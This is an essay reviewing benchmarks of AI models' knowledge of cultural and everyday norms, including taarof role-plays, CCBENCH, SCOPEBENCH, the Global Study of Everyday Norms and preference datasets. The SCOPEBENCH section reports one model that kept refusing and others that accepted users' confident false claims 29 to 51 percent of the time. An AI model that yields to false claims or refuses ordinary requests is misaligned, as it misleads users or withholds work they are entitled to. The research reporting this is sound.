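Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often don't mean exactly what they say. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time", and the passenger should insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tests models on this practice with 450 role-plays, which five native speakers reviewed. In one, the model plays an employee in an Iranian office whose boss gets up to pour some coffee and asks, "Do you want some coffee?" According to the answer key, the employee should decline at first.

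About 30 percent of the scenarios call for a direct answer instead. For example, a chief executive who turned down an employee's traditional tea could seem disrespectful. GPT-4 labels whether each reply meets the expectation, and its labels matched human labels on 94 percent of 50 replies.

Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, responded correctly in 34 to 42 percent of the scenarios that called for taarof. On a sample of scenarios, eleven native speakers averaged 81.8 percent, eleven people who grew up with Persian as a heritage language averaged 60.0 percent, and eleven non-Iranians averaged 42.3 percent. The models scored much higher, at 76 to 93 percent, where taarof was inappropriate, but someone who had never heard of it and accepted every offer would also do well on many of those scenarios.

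Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6 to 68.6 percent and GPT-4o's by 33 points. On surveys, switching to the local language had not reliably brought models' answers closer to those of its speakers. It may work better here because taarof consists largely of set exchanges that appear in Persian text but rarely in English text. Removing "in Iran" from the English prompts made almost no difference to the larger models' scores, so naming the country had not helped them use what they knew.

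General politeness is a poor measure of whether a reply follows taarof. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's replies polite, but only 41.7 percent fitted taarof. Models also sometimes did the right thing for the wrong reason. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o insisted on paying, as the answer key requires, but explained that men customarily pay. Taarof calls for the same offer whoever is at the table. A benchmark that scores only the act would mark GPT-4o's answer correct despite the wrong reason.

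### Cues that nobody points out

People seldom state their culture when they ask a chatbot for help, so *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) places clues to their culture in earlier conversations. It uses 60 fictional patients, ten from each of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Maori, Nepali and Vietnamese), who differ in how closely they follow their culture's norms.

Each patient accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each of the culture's values at random, and the average score of the values behind a norm determines whether the patient follows it. For example, the Afghan norm that a patient may hesitate to ask questions rests on two values, respect for authority and politeness. A patient who accepts both values follows the norm, one who rejects both avoids it, and one who accepts only one is neutral.

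The model reads 18 earlier chats that reveal these habits without stating where the patient comes from. It then answers a real question from a health forum. GPT-5.2 checks the answer against a list of recommendations suited to that patient. The main score combines F, the share of recommendations met for norms the patient follows, with A, the share met for norms the patient avoids:

score = 2FA / (F + A)

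GPT-5.2 had the highest score when it read the chats, 0.115, from F = 0.065 and A = 0.517. It had reached A = 0.473 without any chats, so most of its success with patients who avoid a norm came from overlooking the norm. Even when the prompt stated each patient's norms, the best F was only 0.267, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other models tested were DeepSeek-R1, a 90-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen 3.5.

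The exact figures may be unreliable, because GPT-5.2's verdicts matched those of two human annotators only 62 and 64 percent of the time. The patients are also more predictable than real people. Simple arithmetic on their general values determines every norm, whereas real people's answers to value questionnaires barely predicted how they ranked values in particular situations.

The cultural part of *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) hides breaches of custom inside ordinary tasks. It has 100 scenarios for each of ten countries, in the local language. In one Turkish example, a user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which is disrespectful in Türkiye. A language model with web search proposed the taboos and wrote the scenarios, and two native speakers per country selected the final ones.

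A response passes if it points out the problem. The sensitivity rate is the percentage of passes among responses that engaged with the request, so a model that gave 90 relevant responses and flagged the taboo in 45 of them would score 50 percent. The researchers tested ten leading models and 27 local ones, and found that models that resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules) were not always culturally aware. The rate does not penalize false alarms, so a model that warned users about every conceivable custom would probably score well but be tiresome to use.

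### Who a norm applies to

Knowing a norm includes knowing whom it applies to. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,348 norms from 49 countries that its annotators labelled culture-specific, and 975 that they labelled universal. One culture-specific norm is the Chinese rule against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, which resembles a funeral rite. The universal norms come from sources such as human-rights declarations and medical ethics, and include the ban on torture.

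The 21 models rarely called a culture-specific norm universal, at most 7.6 percent of the time. They differed widely on the opposite error. Llama 4 Scout called 0.2 percent of the universal norms specific, while GPT-4.1 called 70 percent specific. The pattern reversed when Liang and colleagues asked, for each of four countries, whether a norm was specifically tied to that country's culture. Every model then made more mistakes on the specific norms, up to 33 percent for Llama 4 Maverick.

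Part of this reversal probably comes from the answer key, which ties each specific norm to one source country and counts a "yes" for any other country as an error. Upright chopsticks are associated with funerals in both China and Japan, so a model that correctly said yes to both could lose the point.

The labels also mix two ideas of a norm, what people ought to do and what they actually do. A ban on torture is universal only in the first sense. The universal norms are mostly about rights and harm, while many of the others are about manners, so a model could sort them by topic without any information about how widely each one applies.

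The last task is closer to a real conversation. GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements that misrepresent how widely a norm applies, for instance by presenting a local custom as everyone's duty, and then judged how the models responded. Excluding one model that kept refusing, the models accepted the mistake or added another in 29 to 51 percent of responses. Six models that had sorted norms with at least 97 percent accuracy still made these errors 40 to 42 percent of the time. Like the models in CultureLens, they seem to accept confident false claims too easily.

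Norms also differ in whether they apply to a machine. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates norms between people from norms that people expect an AI system to observe when it talks to them. The Sudanese norm of arriving on time for a gathering applies only between people, because a chatbot doesn't attend gatherings. The Canadian norm against bringing up someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited applies to both people and AI systems.

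The researchers wrote 40 prompts for each of NormAd's norms, varying the kind of request, the way the norm comes up, and whether the prompt names the country. One language model picked out the relevant norms and another checked for violations. When the prompt didn't name a country, Gemini 2 Flash broke norms between people (for example by encouraging the user to break them) in 22 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 15 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4 percent. Naming the country reduced Gemini's rate to 16 percent, left GPT-4o's unchanged and raised Claude's to 7 percent.

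Rates for norms that apply to the AI system itself were similar, from 5 to 23 percent. Cheng and colleagues call these results exploratory because no human experts checked the judges' verdicts. The norms also come from a guide to manners between people, such as the Egyptian expectation that guests leave some food, and people may expect quite different behavior from a chatbot.

### Guides for outsiders and questions that invite clichés

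Several of these benchmarks draw on the same source, the Cultural Atlas. NormAd and CultureLens use it directly, and Cultural Compass borrowed NormAd's norms. The taarof scenarios cite it for their rule about declining coffee. CCBENCH's health profiles come from Mosaica, one of the two organisations that produce the Atlas. A model's good results on several of these tests therefore don't independently confirm each other.

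A guide for outsiders helps them avoid offence, but it describes a country in a form visitors can use. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas captures only the dominant account of each country and leaves out variation between regions and classes. The answer key doesn't account for an Egyptian family that thinks leaving food is wasteful. The Atlas is also online, so models may have been trained on it, in which case a good score would partly measure memory.

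Asking residents avoids descriptions written for foreigners, but the answers can still oversimplify a culture. In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) object that questions like BLEnD's call for generalisations, such as what young people in Spain usually drink at a nightclub. Spaniards will generalise differently, and the easiest answer to agree on is often the stereotype. Moving a question between countries can also produce nonsense, such as asking for the main Thanksgiving dish in China.

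Stereotypes can be hard to see in what a model writes. In Liu and colleagues' study of film plots, people from China, India, Iran and the United States rated norms that GPT-4 had drawn from their own country's films. The raters found these norms less stereotyped but more generic than norms written by people, and about as accurate, except for a small gap in China. But when the researchers asked GPT-4 how far people from a country would agree with a norm, stereotypes appeared in its answers. A benchmark that checks only whether norms are accurate would reward the generic ones and miss the stereotypes.

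### One key for people who disagree

On average, 3.16 out of five residents gave the most popular answer to a BLEnD question. The multiple-choice version counts only that answer as correct. The short-answer version also accepts an answer that only one resident gave, so its scores don't distinguish usual practices from unusual ones.

CulturalBench drops questions on which fewer than four out of five residents agree, which makes the answer key more reliable but removes many customs that vary within a country. It allows several correct answers when residents agree on more than one, such as chopsticks and spoons as utensils used in China. Models averaged 49.6 percent on questions with one correct answer and 20.9 percent on the 142 questions with several, while people's scores on the two types differed by only 6 points.

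Even native speakers departed from the answer key in 18 percent of the scenarios that called for taarof. Some may have made mistakes, but others may come from families that observe the ritual less strictly. Unlike a fixed key, thick evaluation could distinguish these cases, because community members assess what a response means in context.

### Naming the country

Almost all of BLEnD's questions name the country they are about. Branco and colleagues measured how much that hint affects accuracy. They wrote Tuguesice-PT, a set of 327 questions in European Portuguese that never mention Portugal, and adapted 232 BLEnD questions for comparison. Each model answered both sets twice, first with the question alone and then with an instruction to assume the context of Portuguese culture. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

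| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question alone | Tuguesice-PT, with instruction | BLEnD-style, question alone | BLEnD-style, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 57.2 | 44.0 | 47.0 |

Gemini's score on the Portuguese questions rose from 36 to 78 percent when it was given a hint that they were about Portugal. Its score on the BLEnD-style questions, which already contained the hint, did not improve. Gemini could answer most of the Portuguese questions but had often not interpreted them as being about Portugal. Questions that contain the hint don't reveal this failure, but a Portuguese user would encounter it when asking an ordinary question.

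Gervásio, a version of Llama trained further on Portuguese, scored 14 points higher than Llama when given the question alone, but slightly lower when an instruction named the country. The extra training seems to have taught Gervásio more about which country to assume than about the country itself. Developers need to know both which country a model assumes and what it knows about that country. A single score can't measure both, so a benchmark should report results with and without the country named.

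Tuguesice-PT's questions, however, are further from daily life than the ones it criticises. Its guidelines require factual questions with one short answer that anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal would know. Examples include who the first king was and what year the republican revolution took place. The guidelines also exclude generalisations, which rules out most practices, because a question like "what do people do when a friend offers to pay?" has no single factual answer. The test measures knowledge that Portuguese people share, but someone could learn all of it without knowing how to behave at dinner in Lisbon.

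### What people say is done

Most of the answer keys in these benchmarks record what people say is done or should be done. For some purposes this is still better than a value survey, because a statement about snacks or seats concerns a definite act that residents see every day, and they are unlikely to be badly wrong about it. They may be less reliable about things that happen out of sight or carry moral weight, as the Saudi men were about one another's views on women's work. More respondents, such as those the Global Study of Everyday Norms has in 90 societies, would help with representativeness, but their answers would still be reports. Finding out how often guests in Egypt leave food on their plates would require observing them at meals.

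## What models know about everyday norms in 90 societies

Most everyday-norm benchmarks cover different situations in different countries. A model could answer correctly that guests in Egypt should leave some food and that Indonesians don't open presents straight away, yet be unable to predict which country is stricter about eating on a bus. To compare the countries, researchers need people in both to rate the same act on the same scale, as they do for bribery in value surveys.

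The Global Study of Everyday Norms asked people in 90 societies how appropriate everyday behaviours are in different situations. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) combined 15 behaviours (such as kissing, arguing, eating and using a mobile phone) with ten situations (such as a funeral, a job interview, a bus and a party) to make 150 scenarios. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people each rated a random selection of these on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate". The researchers coded the answers from −2.5 to +2.5 and averaged them for each scenario in each society, typically from about 54 ratings.

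The samples are not representative. Local teams recruited people by email, on social media or through survey companies, and on average, students made up 70 percent of each society's sample. To satisfy local ethics reviewers, the Saudi team left out kissing, and the Kuwaiti team left out kissing and flirting.

Ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) gives the example of listening to music on headphones, which people worldwide consider fine on the street but wrong at a funeral.

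### Estimating American norms

Within a single country, models estimate average ratings of everyday norms very well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate the average American rating of each of 555 scenarios. The averages came from 555 Americans, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and no participant's own ratings came closer to the averages. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer than at least 98 percent of participants.

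The comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average while people gave their own ratings. A dog owner might rate bringing a dog on a bus at 8 while knowing that most people would rate it at 4, and the difference would count as an error. Strimling and colleagues argue that people's ratings are mainly estimates of a shared standard, but they also suggest a test in which people predict the average too. Until someone runs that test, the result shows that models can predict the average American rating well, but not that they can predict it better than Americans can.

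The models also made some large mistakes, and different models often made the same ones. Americans gave reading in church an average rating of 6.43, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. The researchers suspect that participants thought of hymn books and scripture, while the models interpreted the phrase as reading alone during the service.

### Size and pattern

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports a similar task for all 90 societies in the Global Study. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating of each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the five answers.

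For every scenario, they tested whether the model got the size and the pattern of the differences between societies right. For size, they divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio below 1 means that the model made societies look too similar. For the pattern, meaning which societies were stricter and which more permissive, they correlated the estimates with the survey averages across societies.

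A model can succeed on one measure and fail on the other. The figures below are invented ratings of eating on a bus in four societies.

| | Survey | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Society 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.25 |
| Society 3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Society 4 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Size ratio | | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 |

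Model A ranks the four societies perfectly but makes them look too alike. Model B has differences of the right size, but its estimates are unrelated to which societies are strict. Model C does badly on both measures, and the real models were most like Model C:

| Model | Size ratio | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
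| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models estimated differences between societies at less than half the size the survey measured. Sampling noise in the survey explains little of this, since correcting for it raised the ratios of estimated to measured size only to between 0.47 and 0.54, and the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The researchers first noticed the underestimation in GPT-5's answers. Before testing the other three models, they publicly registered a prediction that those models would show it too.

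The last column shows how these results fit with the American ones. Most of the variation in the ratings comes from the situation and the behaviour, and people everywhere largely agree about those. A model that ignored the society's name and always gave the worldwide average for each behaviour in each situation would still rate shouting at a funeral as worse than talking at a party, so it would do well in any one country. High accuracy in the United States is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what is distinctive about American norms, let alone Algerian ones.

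The models also compared less well with individual respondents than in the American study. In the average society, GPT-5.4's estimates were closer to the survey averages than 46 percent of respondents' ratings were, and Claude Opus 4.6's were closer than 82 percent. Every model fell to 17 percent or lower in at least one society. One likely reason is that the models were too strict overall. GPT-5.4 rated behaviour 0.64 points less acceptable than respondents did, the largest gap of the four models, and Claude had the smallest gap, at 0.19.

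### Kissing and talking

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other models.

Survey respondents also chose the main reason someone might disapprove of each behaviour. The more often they chose "vulgar" over "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense" for a behaviour, the better the models identified which societies were strict about it. This held after Eriksson and colleagues accounted for how much societies differed on each scenario. They suggest that people write more explicitly about differences in what counts as vulgar, so models have more text to learn from. Fifteen behaviours are too few to be confident about this.

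Norms about kissing may also be easier to infer from a country's values. In the Global Study, societies that put care and liberty above loyalty and purity were more tolerant of vulgar behaviour. They also tended to be less religious and more accepting of divorce and homosexuality. A model that knew a country's answers to a value survey could probably make a reasonable guess about kissing in the park, but those answers would help it much less with talking in a library. If so, a model's agreement with a value survey would extend to some everyday norms and not others, though nobody has tested this directly.

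### Richer and poorer societies

To compare societies, Eriksson and colleagues first removed each model's overall tendency to rate a society too strictly or too leniently. The remaining errors were smaller for more developed societies, and their correlation with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, ranged from −0.52 to −0.77.

Most of this gradient disappeared once the researchers accounted for two features of the survey ratings. More developed societies tended to have norms closer to the worldwide average, which are easier to guess without knowing anything about the society. Their average ratings were also more spread out between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios. The models' ratings were 1.3 to 1.6 times as spread out across scenarios as respondents' ratings, so they should be closest where respondents used more of the scale.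 After the adjustment, a small link with development remained for GPT-5 and Gemini, but there was no clear link for the other two models.

The adjustment doesn't rule out a bias towards rich countries, because development and the spread of ratings are so closely correlated that the analysis can't cleanly separate them. Careless answering could also produce a narrow spread, since random ratings pull averages towards the middle. The share of respondents who passed an attention check varied widely between societies.

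All four models also recovered more of each society's departure from the worldwide average for Asian societies than for Western ones, which is further evidence against a simple Western advantage. By contrast, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on moral values, comparing their estimates with survey data from 90,802 people in 48 nations. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped others, especially those in the Middle East.

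### Local languages and the American default

Prompting in the language of the survey helped a little. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, it raised the correlation across societies by 0.04 to 0.12. It also reduced how much models understated the differences between societies by 22 to 69 percent, but the larger differences were not always more accurate. When the researchers prompted models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages, using each country's own language made the differences more accurate in only two models, and the improvement was about as large as the margin of uncertainty.

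Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia is a cleaner test because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation can't explain their differences. The researchers calculated how much a model's estimated difference between the two countries grew for each point of difference in the survey. A model that recovered the differences in full would score 1. The four models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, so their estimates captured essentially none of the differences between the two societies. The comparison excludes kissing, on which the models were usually most accurate, because the Saudi survey omitted it.

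When the prompt named no society, three models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States a close second. But when the 90 societies' actual survey ratings were ranked by closeness to each model's default ratings, the United States came between fourth and twenty-fourth. A user who doesn't mention a country therefore gets roughly the model's estimate of American norms, which differs from what the Americans in the survey said.

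### Missing knowledge or poor calibration

Eriksson and colleagues leave open whether the models lack information about particular societies or have it but do not reflect it in these estimates. The estimated differences between societies were still about half the measured size or less when the researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was in a society, or used a scale from 0 to 100. A general tendency to keep estimates close together does not explain this, because the models' estimates varied widely across scenarios.

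Some compression is sensible when a forecaster knows little. Let c be the size ratio and r the correlation. If a model gets the worldwide average for a scenario right, its squared error across societies, as a share of the error from giving every society that average, is

relative error = 1 + c² − 2rc

For GPT-5, with averages of 0.49 and 0.27, this comes to 0.98, so its country-specific estimates would be only about 2 percent better than estimates that ignore the country. Gemini's would be 9 percent better, and Claude's would be no better. These figures are rough because the averages combine scenarios on which the models did well and badly.

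The error is smallest when c equals r, so a model with a correlation of 0.27 should make the differences between societies about a quarter of their real size. Stretching GPT-5's estimates until the differences were as large as the survey's would raise the relative error to 1.46. Poor calibration could explain why the differences are too small, but not why the correlations are low, since rescaling a scenario's estimates leaves its correlation unchanged. To improve, a model would need more information about individual societies, or a prompt that draws out information it already has.

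Models compress differences between countries in some studies and exaggerate them in others. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that country prompts left answers to value questions short of the target country's position on the cultural map. Chae and colleagues found that plain country prompts exaggerated the differences among six countries. A model forecasting an average can choose a cautious middle value, which a model answering as one person often can't do. This can't fully explain why the results differ, because models answered as people in both studies of value questions.

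The results also may not hold for newer models. Eriksson and colleagues used GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 to review drafts of their paper but did not test either model. In the tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered without first reasoning through the question, which may have hurt their performance.

### What the ratings leave out

The use of student samples could have made the models look worse than they are if the models were estimating the norms of ordinary adults. But asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30 across 54 societies. Averages for students alone were almost identical to those for everyone, though this is partly because students made up most of the samples. The Global Study also shared questions on belief in God, gender equality and personal freedom with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and these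 provide better support for the ratings. Societies' averages on these questions correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from representative samples. The ratings are therefore a reasonable reference, but the positions of individual societies could still be wrong.

Even perfect samples would record only respondents' own judgments of what is appropriate, which can differ from what they think others approve of and from what they do. The Global Study did ask some participants how common each behaviour was, though their answers record only what they believe others do. Worldwide, they considered the more common scenarios more appropriate, with a correlation of 0.84. But each scenario received only about 377 of these ratings, or roughly four per society, which is too few to identify places where people often do what they call inappropriate.

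## Records of behaviour as a reference for benchmarks

A benchmark based on behaviour could keep the scoring rules of a survey-based benchmark and change only the reference. For example, it would use the share of people who actually attend religious services every week, rather than the share who say they do. A model can't attend a service, so it would have to forecast how many people do. Researchers can compare a model's own choices with people's in only a few settings, such as economic games and conversations with users.

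There seems to be no large benchmark that scores models country by country against observed conduct. Several kinds of data could go into one.

| Record | What it captures | Who is missing | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time diaries | What people report doing on one day | People who won't keep a diary | How long do people spend on prayer, housework or visiting relatives? |
| Phone locations and purchases | Visits and transactions | People without phones, other companies' customers, people who pay cash | How many people go to a place of worship in an ordinary week? |
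| Field experiments | One act in a staged situation | Everyone outside the places researchers chose | Do clerks report a stranger's lost wallet? |
| Economic games | Decisions about money under fixed rules | People whom researchers can't recruit to play | How much do people share with a stranger? |
| Choices between AI responses | Which response a user prefers | People who don't use or rate AI systems | What kind of advice do users want from a chatbot? |

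People missing from the records can badly distort the results. *Social and Spatial Clustering of People at Humanity's Largest Gathering*, a 2016 study of a mass gathering in India, used phone records to estimate attendance. Only 71.3 percent of people in India had a mobile subscription, and an estimated 40.6 percent of phone owners at the gathering never used their phones there. If visitors owned phones at the national rate, even records from every phone company would have included only about 42 percent of them. The market share of the company that supplied the records also varied so much by state that using the national average could make a state's count wrong by more than a factor of two. A benchmark covering many countries would need similar corrections for each, and errors in those corrections could look like cultural differences.

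### Scoring weekly attendance

The table shows how four possible forecasts of weekly attendance would score against the 22 percent that Americans report and the 5 percent in Pope's phone data. The score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance.

| Model's forecast of weekly attendance | Score against the survey (22%) | Score against the phone data (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 1.00 |
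| 0% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.55 |

A model that answers 22 percent matches the survey perfectly. It overstates the behavioural figure more than fourfold, yet still scores 0.78 against it. A model that answers that nobody attends weekly scores 0.84. The 22 percent answer gets a similar Wasserstein score, 0.83. In a benchmark of 100 questions, a model that gave this answer and got everything else right would still average 0.998.

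Besides changing the reference, a conduct benchmark should therefore report errors both in percentage points and as ratios, because many of the practices it would cover are uncommon. It should also allow for uncertainty in the record. For example, the 22 percent forecast would score 0.85 against Pope's broader count of 9 percent, which included visits on any day of the week.

### Models and people in economic games

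*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a large benchmark of conduct. It tested 20 models on tasks that include predicting how people played economic games on the online platform MobLab, whose records cover tens of thousands of players from more than 50 countries. Given a player's earlier rounds, the best model, Claude Opus 5, predicted the next move with an average error of 17.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Leading general-purpose models also understated how much people differ, with predictions that had only 53 to 70 percent of the human spread across the game, survey and personality tasks.

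The main results combine players from all countries, so they don't show whether a model can tell Brazilian players from Japanese ones. Huang and colleagues used game records from 6,279 people for the evaluation, an average of at most about 125 per country if the sample included every country. Scoring countries separately would probably require more of the full collection.

In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot, which grows and is then divided among everyone. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), contributions varied substantially across 15 countries but fell over repeated rounds in almost every population. A model could therefore learn the common decline without learning anything about a particular country.

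In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), ten of eleven models failed to reproduce even that decline, although a simple program that cooperates when others cooperate did reproduce it. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do, people cooperate in 20 to 50 percent of cases across studies. Every model either cooperated far more often or never cooperated. People contribute more when players can pay to punish others, but four of the nine models for which the researchers could make the comparison contributed less.

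Few studies compare models with people in several cultures. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, sex, education, income and city of people who had chosen between lotteries in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. Both models made more cautious choices than the people did. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, prompting in Chinese made the match worse.

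These data are poorly suited to comparing cultures. The Dhaka sample consisted mainly of taxi drivers, all men and none with a degree, while 85.5 percent of the Nanjing sample had one. The lotteries also differed between cities. Even if the models had matched every group, they might have reproduced differences between taxi drivers and graduates rather than between Bangladesh and China.

More records exist for other games, such as the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) collected instructions from 108 dictator game experiments in 12 countries to test whether chatbots predict how people split the money. But the collection includes only experiments with instructions available in English. Some versions also let players take money or required them to give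 all or nothing, so a difference between two countries could come from the rules of the game.

Changing the language of the prompt cannot replace human data from different countries. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that models cooperated more or less often depending on the prompt language, but the wording also differed between languages, and the paper does not present the result as evidence of a cultural mechanism.

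More generally, behaviour in games may not predict conduct elsewhere. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) acknowledges this doubt about its own games and notes that small design details can change how people play.

### Synthetic cultural agents

González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, built models to stand in for six small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Aché of Paraguay. They call these models synthetic cultural agents. A program searched the web for descriptions of each society and condensed them into a profile, and GPT-3.5 then played games as a member of that society. Agents for societies that cooperate mainly within families, such as the Machiguenga of Peru, played more selfishly than the Aché agent.

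The researchers describe the resemblance to human results as qualitative. Human results existed for only three of the six societies in the dictator game and five in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. The web pages used to build the profiles may also have described those experiments, in which case the agents could have been repeating known results.

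In a later version, *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026) replaced web descriptions with 16 countries' scores on six traits in the Global Preferences Survey, including trust, patience and altruism. They kept only whether each score was above or below zero, and used this to label one response as preferred in each of 658 contrasting pairs. For a country with a positive trust score, the preferred response was the more trusting one. They trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each country, using most of that country's pairs, and asked it questions from the World Values Survey without naming the country.

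The trained agents' trust answers had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the countries' original trust scores, so the training signal carried over to new questions. Their correlation with the trust that people in those countries reported to the World Values Survey was 0.32 (interval −0.22 to 0.77), which is too uncertain to show whether the agents resemble the people. Discarding the size of each score also erased differences between countries. Mexico and Russia were below zero on all six traits, so their agents learned from identical labels.

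The agents also did not learn from behaviour, because the Global Preferences Survey's country scores come from people's answers. Answers to its trust question barely correlated with how often people reported lost wallets, so an agent that reproduced the trust scores perfectly might still predict very little about honesty towards strangers.

### Personas made from purchases and reviews

Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, did start from behaviour. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet individual Americans' shopping histories or film reviews and had it write a persona for each person, including guesses at age, sex, income and other traits. To simulate a group such as people aged 30 to 49, they chose 30 matching personas, had the model predict each one's survey answers, and averaged them.

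Error here is the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the forecast to match the survey. On the General Social Survey, shopping personas had an error of 0.163 and film-review personas 0.169. A prompt that stated only the group's defining characteristic had a lower error, 0.151. The behavioural personas did better than this prompt on some other surveys, but rarely by much.

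Wrong guesses about demographics explain part of the error, which fell when the researchers made personas from other surveys and grouped people by their true characteristics. In three separate runs, personas made from 80 percent of a respondent's answers to the General Social Survey predicted the remaining answers better than the simple prompt did. But those personas contain survey answers, so their success isn't evidence that shopping reveals opinions.

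Lee and colleagues used behaviour as the input and survey answers as the reference. A conduct benchmark would have to reverse the two. Using a model to predict people's purchases from their stated values would test the step from stated values to behaviour, which is assumed in survey-based benchmarks.

### Choosing between chatbot responses

A user's choice among several chatbot responses is also behaviour. Developers routinely collect such choices to train models, but they may not be good evidence of what users value.

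Yao and colleagues tested this on PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people chose between models' responses and explained their preferences. They used only conversations about values or controversial topics, and had a language model sort the reasons people gave, which could be more than one per explanation. People cited agreement with the response's values in 11.4 percent of explanations, helpfulness in 55.7 percent and factual accuracy in 29.5 percent.

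If values often decided these choices, people should mention them more when two responses express very different values. The share mentioning values didn't rise consistently with the difference. It was 5.7 percent for the quarter of pairs with the most similar values, then 15.5, 13.9 and 10.4 percent for the quarters with increasingly different values.

One possible reason is that even the most different responses in PRISM were fairly alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026) asked representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses that deliberately expressed different values. For example, one reply to a grieving user might offer religious comfort and another secular comfort. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same prompts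 freely in English, their responses almost always leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and covered only 41 percent of participants' preferences.

A person who wants a religious reply can't show that preference by choosing between two secular ones. When models generated four responses independently, only 15 percent of sets on average included at least one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses together that represented diverse values raised the figure to 60 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods learned differences in values poorly from PRISM's original responses, but much better from responses written to differ.

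They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. It is better than PRISM for studying values because people choose from more distinct responses. But a person may still prefer the religious reply because it is warmer or better written. About 44 percent of the annotations include a written explanation, so researchers could check this by sorting the reasons as Yao and colleagues did.

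Even when people choose between chatbot replies based on their values, their choice shows what they want from a chatbot, which may differ from how they live. A grieving user might choose the reply that mentions faith even if they have not attended a religious service for years.

### Poverty, meaning and consent

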